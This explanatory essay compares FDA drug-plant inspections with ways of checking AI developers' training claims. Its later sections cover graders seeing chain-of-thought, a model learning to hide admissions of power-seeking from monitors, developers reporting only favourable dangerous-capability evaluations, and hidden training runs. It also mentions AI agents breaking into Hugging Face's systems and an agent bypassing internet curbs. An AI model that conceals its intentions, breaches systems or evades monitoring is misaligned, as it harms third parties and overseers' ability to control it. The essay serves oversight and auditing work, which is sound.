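In December 2022 FDA joined an investigation of infections with a drug-resistant strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. According to FDA's *Global Pharma Healthcare Private Limited* (2023), the outbreak affected more than 80 patients, of whom four died and at least 14 lost vision. FDA traced it to eye drops that Global Pharma made in Tamil Nadu, India, and that two other companies sold in the United States.

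FDA had no record of inspecting the plant before, according to CBS News' *FDA finds dirty equipment, dozens of other issues at eye drops factory*. Its investigators arrived on 20 February 2023, more than two weeks after the first recall (Medical Xpress (2023)).

The problems were fairly easy to find. Operators in the sterile area wore no sterile goggles, which left the skin around their eyes exposed, and supposedly clean garments were stained and worn out. Global Pharma had run its filling machine outside the machine's design limits for every batch of drops it sent to the United States. The drops came in multi-use bottles but contained no preservative, and the company had not tested whether they could resist germs once a patient opened the bottle. An ordinary inspection a year earlier would very probably have caught some of these problems.

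Global Pharma's eye drops were sold over the counter, so they reached shops without the review and factory visit that usually precede approval of a prescription drug (Fortune, 2023). Investigators were likely to visit the plant only for a surveillance inspection, and FDA has a backlog of those. Later in 2023, this outbreak led FDA to inspect another Indian maker of eye drops for the first time.

### A warning that managers overruled

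Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer, made the active ingredient of valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, and sold it to companies including Teva. An FDA investigator, Massoud Motamed, inspected its plant in Linhai from 15 to 19 May 2017 (FDAnews' *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2017)). According to Global Key Solutions, he wrote on Form 483 that analysts had repeated tests until they got satisfactory results and had not investigated "ghost peaks" in their chromatograms. An unexplained peak may come from the instrument or from a contaminant, and a plant can't tell which without investigating.

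In *How a Tainted Heart Drug Made in China Slipped Past the FDA* (2019), Bloomberg reported that Motamed had also found that passing grades had replaced failing results in the official records. He recommended a warning letter, which would probably have stopped FDA from approving new generics from the factory until Huahai fixed the problems. Four months later, managers at FDA's headquarters overruled him and let Huahai correct the problems itself. They noted that FDA had found no violations there in 2010 and 2014, and that the test results in question had not affected the final products.

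In June 2018 a customer complained of an unknown peak in Huahai's valsartan. The peak was NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, and worldwide recalls followed. FDA estimated in *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products* that impurities might have been in the finished drugs for up to four years.

The managers' first reason was weak because they were relying on earlier clean inspections to discount evidence that those inspections might have been wrong. If a plant records passes for tests that failed, its inspections may look clean because of the false records.

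It is less clear that overruling Motamed delayed the discovery of NDMA. FDA blacked out the drug names on the form, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the ghost peaks came from valsartan. A test for leftover solvents exposed the NDMA, and the ghost peaks appeared in a different kind of test. Huahai's American subsidiary, Huahai US, denied in its *Update on Valsartan API* that the 2016 and 2017 inspections had disclosed the impurity, and said FDA had closed both. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA's commissioner, and Janet Woodcock, then the head of CDER, cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from such cases (BioPharma Dive).

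Motamed probably saw Huahai's habit of dismissing unexplained peaks rather than the NDMA itself. But the habit mattered, because Huahai had known of a peak where NDMA would be expected and had dismissed it as noise, as it told investigators in 2018. A warning letter in September 2017 might have forced a review of unexplained peaks, which might have revealed the NDMA some months before the customer found it.

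CDER can have good reasons to choose a milder verdict than an investigator proposes, since it also sees the company's response. In September 2025, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2025) asked FDA what measures it uses when it downgrades a verdict because of a possible shortage, and how often it had met with a company instead of sending a warning letter or imposing an import alert. If FDA published its investigators' recommended classifications alongside the final ones, researchers could check which better predicted later trouble.

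### Records that nobody followed up

As at Able Laboratories, investigators may have read the wrong records at Huahai in 2014, though it is not publicly clear which ones they read.

Two sets of records from before 2014 contained clues. In November 2011 Huahai approved a change to its valsartan process, including a new solvent, to raise output and cut costs. According to FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), the company did not adequately assess whether the change could create toxic impurities. The chromatograms of batches Huahai made in 2012 to validate the process also had at least one unidentified peak where NDMA would be expected.

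An investigator would have had a better chance of spotting the problem in the change record than in the chromatograms, where a small unlabelled peak is easy to overlook. A new solvent is an obvious reason to ask what else the reaction might now produce. But the investigator would still have had to suspect something that most of the industry had missed. Other manufacturers' valsartan also contained NDMA, though at much lower levels. Huahai argued that predicting NDMA went beyond current industry practice, and FDA replied that common practice does not always satisfy CGMP.

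Better record-checking solves only part of this problem. An FDA spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the agency's review of records "relies on manufacturers conducting appropriate tests that are capable of detecting impurities". If none of a plant's tests can detect a contaminant, an investigator who reads every record will miss it, even if the records are honest and complete.

### Banned factories that kept shipping

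When FDA puts a foreign plant on import alert, it can exempt particular drugs. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that over a dozen years FDA had granted such exemptions to more than 20 factories, nearly all in India, covering at least 150 drugs or ingredients.

One of the factories was Sun Pharma's plant at Halol in western India. Three investigators arrived unannounced in 2022 and inspected it for two weeks. They found what looked like metal shavings on equipment, and records showing that Sun had sent vials "blackish" with contamination to the United States. FDA banned the plant's drugs but exempted more than a dozen of them. In 2023 it banned drugs from two Intas plants, including the one where staff had destroyed records, while granting them more than 50 exemptions. Wockhardt had also received exemptions in 2013.

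FDA justified the exemptions by citing the risk of shortages. Woodcock, who approved the practice, said that without it FDA might have had to turn to a "totally unknown manufacturer". FDA told ProPublica that it required extra quality checks before the exempted drugs were shipped, with outside consultants and, in some cases, independent laboratory tests. A former official involved in the exemptions thought the odds of an unsafe or ineffective drug were tiny. But current and former inspectors objected that these safeguards relied on companies that FDA had banned partly for unreliable or deceptive test results.

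FDA could have settled much of this argument by testing the drugs itself. It said it tests them using a "risk-based approach" but would not say which drugs it had tested or what it had found. Woodcock said testing was expensive, and acknowledged that regular testing would have increased FDA's confidence.

ProPublica also counted more than 600 complaints to FDA about exempted drugs from three factories, describing about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. These numbers can't establish that the drugs hurt anyone, because people with cancer or epilepsy go to hospital for many reasons, and FDA received complaints about other manufacturers' versions of some of the same drugs. A fairer test would compare complaints per prescription for the exempted drug and its competitors, but FDA did not look for such patterns.

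The exemptions are defensible, because a cancer patient who goes without cisplatin faces a serious and likely harm, while the harm from a vial made at a badly run plant is uncertain. The secrecy is much harder to defend, because a doctor who knew about the ban could have chosen another manufacturer's version where one was available. FDA first told Congress about the exemptions in 2024, in one footnote of a 25-page report.

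Exemptions may also reduce the pressure on a company to repair its plant. ProPublica reported that when FDA returned to Halol in June 2025, investigators found practically the same faults they had found 11 years earlier. FDA kept the ban and continued to let the exempted drugs in. Still, most of the factories on ProPublica's published list have since come off import alert, which FDA allows only after a plant makes the necessary repairs.

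### Whether a verdict predicts later quality

If inspections work, plants that do well on them should have fewer problems afterwards. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested this on medical device plants, which FDA also inspects, by looking at whether their products were later recalled. An earlier approach counted the violations that investigators cited, but when that count falls, the plant may have improved or the investigator may have grown complacent. George Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering that recalls are a more objective measure because they are "hard to manipulate".

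The data covered 4,767 inspections, and in 1,570 of them the investigator had inspected the same plant before (*Online Appendices A and B*). The hazard of a recall, meaning the rate at which recalls occur, was 21 percent higher after the same investigator's second visit and 57 percent higher after the third, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. If a plant had a 10 percent chance of a recall over some period after a newcomer's inspection, the chance would be about 12 percent after that investigator's second visit and 15 percent after the third. Inspections worked well when the investigator was new to the plant (University of Wisconsin–Madison's *A Fresh Set of Eyes*).

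Enno Siemsen, one of the three researchers, suggested that plant managers relax their standards as they get to know an investigator. That is plausible, but FDA does not assign investigators at random. It might send an investigator back to a plant because she already knows its problems, in which case the problems would cause the repeat visits. The estimate for third visits also rests on only 285 inspections in which the investigator had been to the plant at least twice before. Recalls partly measure honesty, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

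Research on restaurants suggests something similar. Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition* (2014) found that, in raw data from Florida inspections between 2003 and 2010, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than those who had been there before. Restaurants are much simpler than drug factories, but inspectors can get used to poor conditions in either.

The obvious remedy is to rotate investigators. FDA's high staff turnover already produces some rotation, but it often replaces an investigator who knows the plant with an inexperienced one. FDA needs investigators who have seen many plants but not the one they are inspecting. That is hard to arrange in its offices in India and China, where a handful of resident investigators would soon meet the same managers again. Resident investigators make surprise visits much easier, so FDA would do well to keep them and pair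 them with visiting colleagues on some inspections.

### How quickly a verdict goes out of date

In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used FDA's records of drug plant inspections around the world to study what happens between visits. They found that plants commonly drift from their own quality routines over time, that an inspection halts the drift, and that plants differ greatly in how far they drift. Their model uses the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so it treats an increase from one year to two the same as an increase from two years to four. An erratum later reversed the sign of one estimate, for a term combining time since the last inspection with an inspection outcome.

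This finding is more persuasive because FDA visits risky plants sooner, so plants that wait a long time are often those it expected to do well. If they still do worse, the underlying decay may be larger than it looks.

Mergers seem to speed up the decay. Gopesh Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau that power struggles and fear for their jobs distract staff, though a takeover by a healthier company can have the opposite effect. A recent merger would therefore be a good reason to inspect a factory sooner.

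The inspection record of another Huahai factory, in Xunqiao, shows how much a verdict can change. The dates come from ProPublica's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd*, which leaves out preapproval visits.

| End of inspection | FDA's verdict |
|---|---|
| September 2010 | Acceptable |
| August 2013 | Acceptable |
| March 2015 | Acceptable |
| November 2016 | Problems that the company could correct voluntarily |
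| May 2019 | Unacceptable |
| July 2021 | Acceptable |
| January 2025 | Unacceptable, followed by a warning letter in June |

A buyer relying on the 2015 verdict would have been wrong by 2019, and one relying on the 2021 verdict would have been wrong by January 2025. The plant may have deteriorated each time, or different investigators may have looked harder. The valsartan plant has a similar history. FDA closed the plant's warning letter after a July 2021 inspection (GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021)), and investigators issued an 11-page Form 483 there in November 2024 (FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2024)).

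FDA inspections in China have also become rarer relative to trade. EIN Presswire reports that the agency made 101.8 inspections there for every billion dollars of drug imports in 2014 and 18.3 in 2024. Part of that drop could be due to existing plants shipping more rather than new plants going uninspected.

### What a clean inspection is worth

A clean inspection means only that one team found nothing significant in the parts of the plant it examined. How much that should reassure a buyer depends on how often investigators find the problems when they visit a bad plant.

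Suppose 10 plants in 100 have serious problems, and no sound plant is wrongly cited. If investigators catch 6 of the 10, then 94 plants pass and 4 of those are bad, so the chance that a plant that passed has serious problems is about 4 percent, down from 10 percent before the inspection. If they catch only 3, then 97 plants pass and 7 of those are bad, so the chance is about 7 percent. Nobody knows FDA's real catch rate. A clean verdict is useful in both cases, but at the lower catch rate it reduces the chance of serious problems by less than a third.

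Serious findings deserve more trust than clean verdicts. An investigator who finds an unreported failing result can copy the file, and the company can dispute the finding. A company has no reason to dispute a clean verdict, so a mistake there may go unnoticed until patients fall ill or a customer runs its own test.

### What testing the drugs adds

Laboratories, not factory inspections, first exposed the contamination in both the eye drops and the valsartan. FDA tested unopened bottles of Global Pharma's drops and found 18 batches that were not sterile. It then sequenced the genomes of the bacteria, and those from three batches closely matched more than 85 samples from patients, which tied the bottles to the outbreak more directly than any inspection could have.

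Product testing also revealed a mistake in Huahai's explanation. The company concluded that only one of its valsartan processes produced NDMA, but FDA found NDMA in batches made by another process that did not use the solvent Huahai had blamed.

A tester can buy a drug from a pharmacy without warning the manufacturer, and does not depend on the plant's records, translators or choice of what to show. This makes testing a good check on plants that FDA has never visited and on drugs exempted from a ban. The European Union requires laboratories on its own territory to check drugs made in India and China. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the US Department of Defense was testing more than three dozen generics and had already found potency and other quality problems.

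Product testing can also miss defects. Defending FDA's record, Gottlieb and Woodcock wrote that its laboratories had tested 323 products from around the world, more than 100 of them from India, and that all had met American standards (RAPS). This is evidence against the idea that foreign drugs are commonly bad. But if 0.9 percent of all products were defective, a random sample of 323 would contain no defective ones about 5 percent of the time. For a sample of 100, the same would be true if about 3 percent were defective. FDA also tested against published standards or the limits in the companies' applications. Valsartan containing NDMA might have passed, because before 2018 hardly anyone thought to set a limit for NDMA.

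India's health ministry disputed FDA's findings on the eye drops and said its own samples were uncontaminated and of standard quality (Vision Monday). Both governments could have reported their results correctly. If one bottle in 20 is contaminated, a laboratory that tests 20 bottles will find no contamination about 36 percent of the time. The two governments may also have tested different batches. The genetic match with the patients' bacteria makes it very hard to explain FDA's positive results as a laboratory error.

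FDA's tests established that the drops were contaminated, but the agency still needed the inspection because only investigators at the plant could learn how operators dressed, how they ran the filling machine and what the company had never checked.

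## Checking claims about AI training against the developer's own records

People outside an AI company are in much the same position as a laboratory that has only the finished drug. They can question the finished model but learn little from its answers about how the developer trained it.

### How developers train a model

A large language model produces text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of a word across an enormous collection of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, graders score the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader may be a simple program that tests whether the fault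 is gone, or another language model. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI said in 2025 that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models to do this through RL.

Someone who queries the finished model can't see the text it learned from, the scores or the failed attempts. Asking the model about its training doesn't help much, because its answers can draw only on what that training happened to teach it.

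Querying a model can sometimes refute a claim about its training. If a developer claims to have removed a set of documents from the training data and the model recites a page from one of them, something went wrong. But a model that recites nothing may still have learned from the documents.

### Four claims and their records

A training claim is a developer's statement about how it trained a model. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should have before they continue any advanced RL run (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The corresponding claim to check is that graders did not see the reasoning in a particular run. A developer may also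 claim that it paused training, as OpenAI did in August when it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Other possible claims are that it removed certain data before training, or that it reported every relevant evaluation run, meaning every time it tested the model for a dangerous ability or some other property.

| Training claim | Record that would confirm it | Surrounding record that would expose an omission |
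|---|---|---|
| Graders did not see the model's written reasoning | The saved inputs to the graders | The training code and its history, which identify every grader that affected a reward |
| The developer removed certain data | The data manifest, a list of every file used in training | Storage logs of the files the training job read, and the origin of any text written by earlier models |
| The developer paused training for a stated period | The job scheduler's log of which jobs ran on which chips, and when | Cloud bills, power readings and saved copies of the model |
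| The developer reported all relevant evaluation runs | The run registry, a list of evaluations that staff fill in before each one starts | The scheduler's log and the record of queries sent to the model |

In FDA's terms, the middle column tests factual integrity and the right-hand column tests contextual integrity. Many of the records in the right-hand column are kept for other purposes, like a warehouse clerk's receipts. For example, a cloud company logs chip use to bill its customers, so a developer who wanted to hide a training run would have to make the bill match its account of the training.

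### Did the graders see the reasoning?

Developers monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, so they want to keep graders from seeing it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may reveal things the model has learned in training not to show in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If a grader gives a lower score for such an admission, the model may learn to leave out the admission but keep the intention.

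An inspector could pick attempts at random and check that the saved input to each grader contains the task and the answer but not the reasoning. She would also need a list of all the graders, because a developer could show her accurate records from its main grader while a rarely used one received the reasoning as well.

Something like this happened at OpenAI. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically, scanned past training runs with it, and found that graders had seen the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) in some of them. For one affected model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the reasoning scored 1.5 percent of the attempts. Redwood, an AI safety research group, adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake, exposing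 the reasoning in 8 percent of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but Redwood does not explain how Anthropic found the error or whether anyone outside the company checked its account.

Anyone with access to the saved inputs could have found errors of this size quickly. If graders see the reasoning in 8 percent of attempts, checking 36 attempts at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case. At 1.5 percent, about 200 checks give the same chance. A short program could search all the inputs. Yet both companies had trained several models before they noticed. As with a drug plant that receives a Form 483, it is fair to ask why their own checks missed the problem.

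The two disclosures don't show how common such errors are. A developer that never scanned its old runs would have nothing to report, and so would look better than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What an outside reviewer could confirm

OpenAI staff shared a draft of their findings with Redwood a week before Redwood published its review. Redwood mostly agreed with the findings and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would have felt on learning that graders had seen the reasoning. But Redwood relied on OpenAI's account and discussions with its staff, and did not inspect the training records as an FDA investigator would.

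OpenAI relied on two main pieces of evidence. First, access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the affected graders' scores. A grader with access agreed with one without access about as often as two graders without access agreed when their instructions were worded slightly differently. Second, a score OpenAI uses to measure how well observers can monitor a model from its reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected part of the training.

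Redwood pointed out that both results could also hold if the exposure had done real damage. Two graders with different instructions might plausibly disagree 3 percent of the time, and a test with that much noise could not rule out an effect on 1 percent of the scores. Even a weak signal can teach a model a lot over a very large training run. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write. If the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of them and seeing the reasoning changed 1 percent of those scores, training would have put the wrong kind of pressure on 1.5 billion tokens.

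Redwood also imagined a case in which the model mentioned a hidden desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised it only in those attempts. In a run of 10 million attempts, that grader would score 150,000, and the admission would appear in 150 of them. (Redwood multiplies the two percentages and gets 1.5 in 10,000, but the correct figure is 1.5 in 100,000.) The model could learn to drop the admission while the monitoring score stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the exposure had made these models suppress signs of this kind at about 3 percent.

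OpenAI also deliberately trained models under such pressure in experiments. All but one of these experiments had more affected attempts than any of the released models, and the researchers did not find the changes they were looking for. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but thought rare admissions of bad motives might be more sensitive.

Redwood had trouble judging the first draft of OpenAI's post because crucial facts were missing. OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions but kept some facts private, including the scale of the RL training, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood concluded that the post looked very reasonable to a reader who assumed the best about what OpenAI had left out, somewhat worse to one who ignored claims made without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence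 to reassure people. FDA's data integrity audits address the last reader's concern. An investigator doesn't have to believe that a company is dishonest, but she has to collect evidence that would still be reliable if it were.

Another outside group may see more of the records. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine OpenAI's claim that "training did not incentivize subversion", meaning that it did not reward models for secretly working against their developers. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will get records of interventions in training, along with "relevant" training data and "selected" models. He objects that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo might still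 learn whether graders saw the models' reasoning, since that affects what training rewards, but whoever selects the data will influence what Apollo can find.

An inspector who found every grader input clean would confirm the claim about training, but not that the model's reasoning is a reliable guide to its intentions. RL that scores only the answers can still change the reasoning, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which may pass on bad habits. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that RL and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that better pretraining and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out any reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect reasoning to become less useful for monitoring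 as models improve.

### Did the developer remove the data?

A data manifest should include a fingerprint for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can compare the manifests from before and after the removal to confirm that the right files are gone.

She then needs to know whether the training job used that manifest. Suppose the manifest lists 9,960 files but the storage log shows that the job read 10,000. The other 40 may be harmless settings files or the documents that the developer claims to have removed. As with a chromatograph's list of injections, the storage log is better evidence than the manifest because nobody wrote it to support the claim.

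The developer may also have removed less than it thinks. Suppose it filtered out documents about making nerve agents, 10 billion documents remain, and one in every 100,000 of those is a forbidden document the filter missed. The data would still contain about 100,000 forbidden documents, but an inspector who read 300 documents at random would have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. She would need to check about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance. That would require software, and software that works like the original filter would probably miss the same documents. The developer could avoid part of this problem by claiming only that it removed what its filter flagged.

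Text written by earlier models is harder to trace. If an older model learned from the removed documents and the developer trained the new model on the older model's answers, the new model could learn the removed content even though none of the original documents are on its manifest. The inspector would also need the manifests of the older model and any models that helped train it.

### Did training stop?

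OpenAI announced a partial pause in training that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and had kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported the pause by quoting the company, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI announced but not of whether the jobs stopped.

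The obvious record to check is the log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. If the claim is true, the log should contain no RL jobs for the named models during the two weeks. OpenAI had announced that other work was continuing, so busy chips would not refute the claim. An inspector would have to check which model each large job had loaded.

An inspector could also use checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. If training stopped, the last checkpoint before the pause should have the same fingerprint as the weights from which training resumed. This check would catch someone who secretly continued the run, but it would miss a copy of the model trained under another name. A job labelled "evaluation" that saved new weights would warrant questions, since testing a model doesn't change its weights.

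OpenAI announced another pause in September. "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (Press Trust of India, September 2026) quoted the company as saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities or only to inference (running a model without changing it). OpenAI set no end date, saying it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) again listed pausing internal training among its precautions but gave no dates. An inspector can't check a pause until the developer has specified which models and activities it covered and when it began and ended.

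### Did the developer report every evaluation?

Selective reporting of evaluations is the AI equivalent of testing into compliance. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if a model succeeds at 20 percent or more of a large pool of dangerous tasks, and the model's true rate is 24 percent. In a single evaluation of 50 tasks from the pool, the model would score below 20 percent by chance about 21 percent of the time. If the developer repeats the evaluation five times with fresh tasks, it has about a 69 percent chance of getting at least one score below 20 percent. It could then publish only that result, with all of its original data.

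Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. A run registry would help if staff had to enter each evaluation, its purpose and the model version before starting, because a missing result would then leave an empty entry. Issuing numbered blank forms in a drug laboratory works the same way.

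Staff could still run an evaluation without registering it. The inspector could look for unregistered evaluations in the log of queries sent to the model, because 50 questions about nerve agents within an hour are unlikely to be routine use. The scheduler's log may also show that someone ran the evaluation software.

It is harder to decide which tests are "relevant". Developers run many tests that they have no duty to publish, such as trials of unfinished evaluation software or tests that crashed halfway. A fair rule would let them leave these out but require them to record the reason at the time, as FDA requires when a laboratory discards a result. Otherwise, a developer could look at the score before deciding whether to call an evaluation a trial.

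### Accounting for chip-hours

An inspector can also look for undeclared work by checking whether all the computing time is accounted for, as FDA investigators do with ingredients. The unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets someone verify it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

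Take an imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips over a 30-day month, or 720 hours.

| Item | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 × 720) | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Declared runs | 6,100,000 | 84.7% |
| Downtime | 600,000 | 8.3% |
| Left to explain | 500,000 | 6.9% |

The remaining 500,000 chip-hours equal the whole cluster running for 50 hours, or about 700 chips running all month. These hours may have ordinary explanations. Chips sit reserved while staff prepare a job, jobs crash and lose their work, and engineers run small tests that nobody thinks to declare. The developer should be able to produce logs for most of this.

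How much the gap matters depends on the claim. Suppose the developer said it had paused a run that uses 2,000 chips. The gap of 500,000 chip-hours would be serious, because it is enough to have continued that run for 250 hours, or about ten of the 14 days. Evaluations are much smaller. If one takes 1,000 chip-hours, 500 would fit in the gap, and five would still fit if the developer explained 99 percent of it. The reconciliation can't help check the claim about graders, because a grader that reads the reasoning would use chips the developer has already declared.

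The inspector should also check the other rows of the table. Someone could log chips as broken while they were working, so the inspector should compare the 600,000 hours of downtime with repair records. Power readings can help show whether the unexplained chips were working. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server, draws 1 kilowatt when working and 0.2 when idle. The cluster should then have used 6.32 million kilowatt-hours in the month if the unexplained chips were idle, and 6.72 million if they were working. A good meter can easily detect a difference of 6 percent. But real chips draw different amounts of power for different jobs, so the inspector would first have to establish how much the declared runs normally use.

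*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that cloud companies already collect much of the data this requires, including chip-hours, types of chip, power draw and network traffic. These records come from a different company with its own reasons to be accurate, so they are more like a supplier's delivery list than a plant's own inventory. But they cover only that provider's machines. A developer that trains in its own buildings, or splits its work among several providers, could produce consistent records for one cluster while an undeclared run took place in another. Ansari also notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical means of checking them.

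Scher and Thiergart suggest having inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. That would give the reconciliation a reliable starting figure, as long as the developer had declared all its data centres.

Software can help sort the unexplained jobs. According to Ansari, programs trained on measurements such as power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. Suppose that figure holds for both training and other work, and 10 of 1,000 jobs are disguised training. The program would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 jobs that are not training. The inspector would then have about 60 jobs to investigate instead of 1,000, but the accuracy would probably fall if the developer were disguising its work. RL is a difficult case for this method because much of the computing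 goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

Counters built into the chips would be better evidence than software logs. Ansari writes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and people can reach them through the chip's firmware. This makes them a little like an audit trail that the analyst can edit. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

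### Running part of the training again

A checker can test a training record by repeating some of the computing, whereas a drug inspector can't remake the same tablets to test a batch record. In partial re-running, the developer hands over the code, the data and two successive checkpoints. The checker starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the later one. If they match, the declared data and code very probably produced the changes between the two checkpoints.

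The developer should hand over the fingerprints of all its checkpoints before it learns which part of the training the checker will repeat. Otherwise it could prepare a clean version of that part, as a plant with 12 weeks' notice can prepare its files.

Repeating all 6.1 million declared chip-hours in the example would cost about $12 million at an assumed price of $2 each. Repeating 1 percent would cost about $122,000, though the checker would also need enough chips of the right type, connected in a similar way. A small sample can be enough if the developer has misdescribed a large part of the run. Suppose the developer divides a run into 100 segments and misdescribes 20 of them. A checker who repeats five at random has a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If only one segment is misdescribed, the chance is 5 percent.

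The results may not match exactly, even if everyone is honest. Chips round their results, and the small differences can grow when thousands of chips add numbers in a slightly different order. The checker has to accept a near match, and a developer might be able to hide a small change within the margin she allows. RL is also harder to check because the model's attempts involve chance. She can start from the saved attempts and check that they led to the recorded weights, but she has to trust that the developer saved all of them.

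Re-running works much better for some of the four claims than for others. It is a strong check on whether data was removed, because a checkpoint trained with extra documents should not match one trained without them. To check claims about graders, the checker can give a sample of the saved inputs to the same grader and see whether it returns the recorded scores. This takes much less computation because no training is repeated, though graders that are language models may give slightly different scores each time. Repeating an evaluation shows whether the published score was typical. Re-running is almost useless for checking a pause, because it can't show that the developer did nothing else.

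OpenAI has repeated training for a related purpose. After it found that graders had seen the reasoning, it trained GPT-5.4 Instant again to find out whether this mistake had changed the model, and the monitoring score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Because OpenAI did the work itself and for a different purpose, the exercise didn't test whether its records were true. But it shows that a developer will sometimes repeat training when the question matters enough.

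An outside checker would also need somewhere to do the work. A developer won't want to send its code, data and weights to the checker's computers, and the checker has little reason to trust results from computers the developer controls. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all parties trust to keep the material secret, and call this "a tall order". They were writing about agreements between rival governments, and a company and its regulator might agree on a site more easily. Cryptographic proof of training could reduce the need for such a site, but Ansari lists it among the least mature of the methods he reviewed.

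The volume of records could also overwhelm inspectors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. They could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of what its agents do in write-once storage. If developers also kept grader inputs, manifests and scheduler logs this way, an inspector could check a few entries at random and trust that nobody had rewritten them, though she would still have to find out what the developer never recorded.

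## Who can inspect an AI developer, and where the comparison fails

The checks in the previous section are useful only if the inspector can get in. FDA investigators have a legal right to enter an American drug plant and read its records. The outside experts now working inside AI companies are there because the companies agreed to have them. The European Commission has the legal power to demand documents and model access from developers of large models, but not to enter their buildings.

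### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules of the EU's AI Act (2024) on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for the source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which is closer to an FDA import alert.

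These powers resemble FDA's requests for records, in that the developer gets a deadline and its own staff gather the material. The Commission could miss whatever it did not know to ask about, as with the refrigerator at Ranbaxy.

American states require less. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law's safety provisions, which include a duty to publish a safety framework (Charnock and colleagues). But the developer chooses the auditor, while a drug company has no say in which investigator FDA sends.

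Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt mainly with who does the checking, and neither would have sent state inspectors into AI companies. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors through which people could report an auditor's misconduct.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

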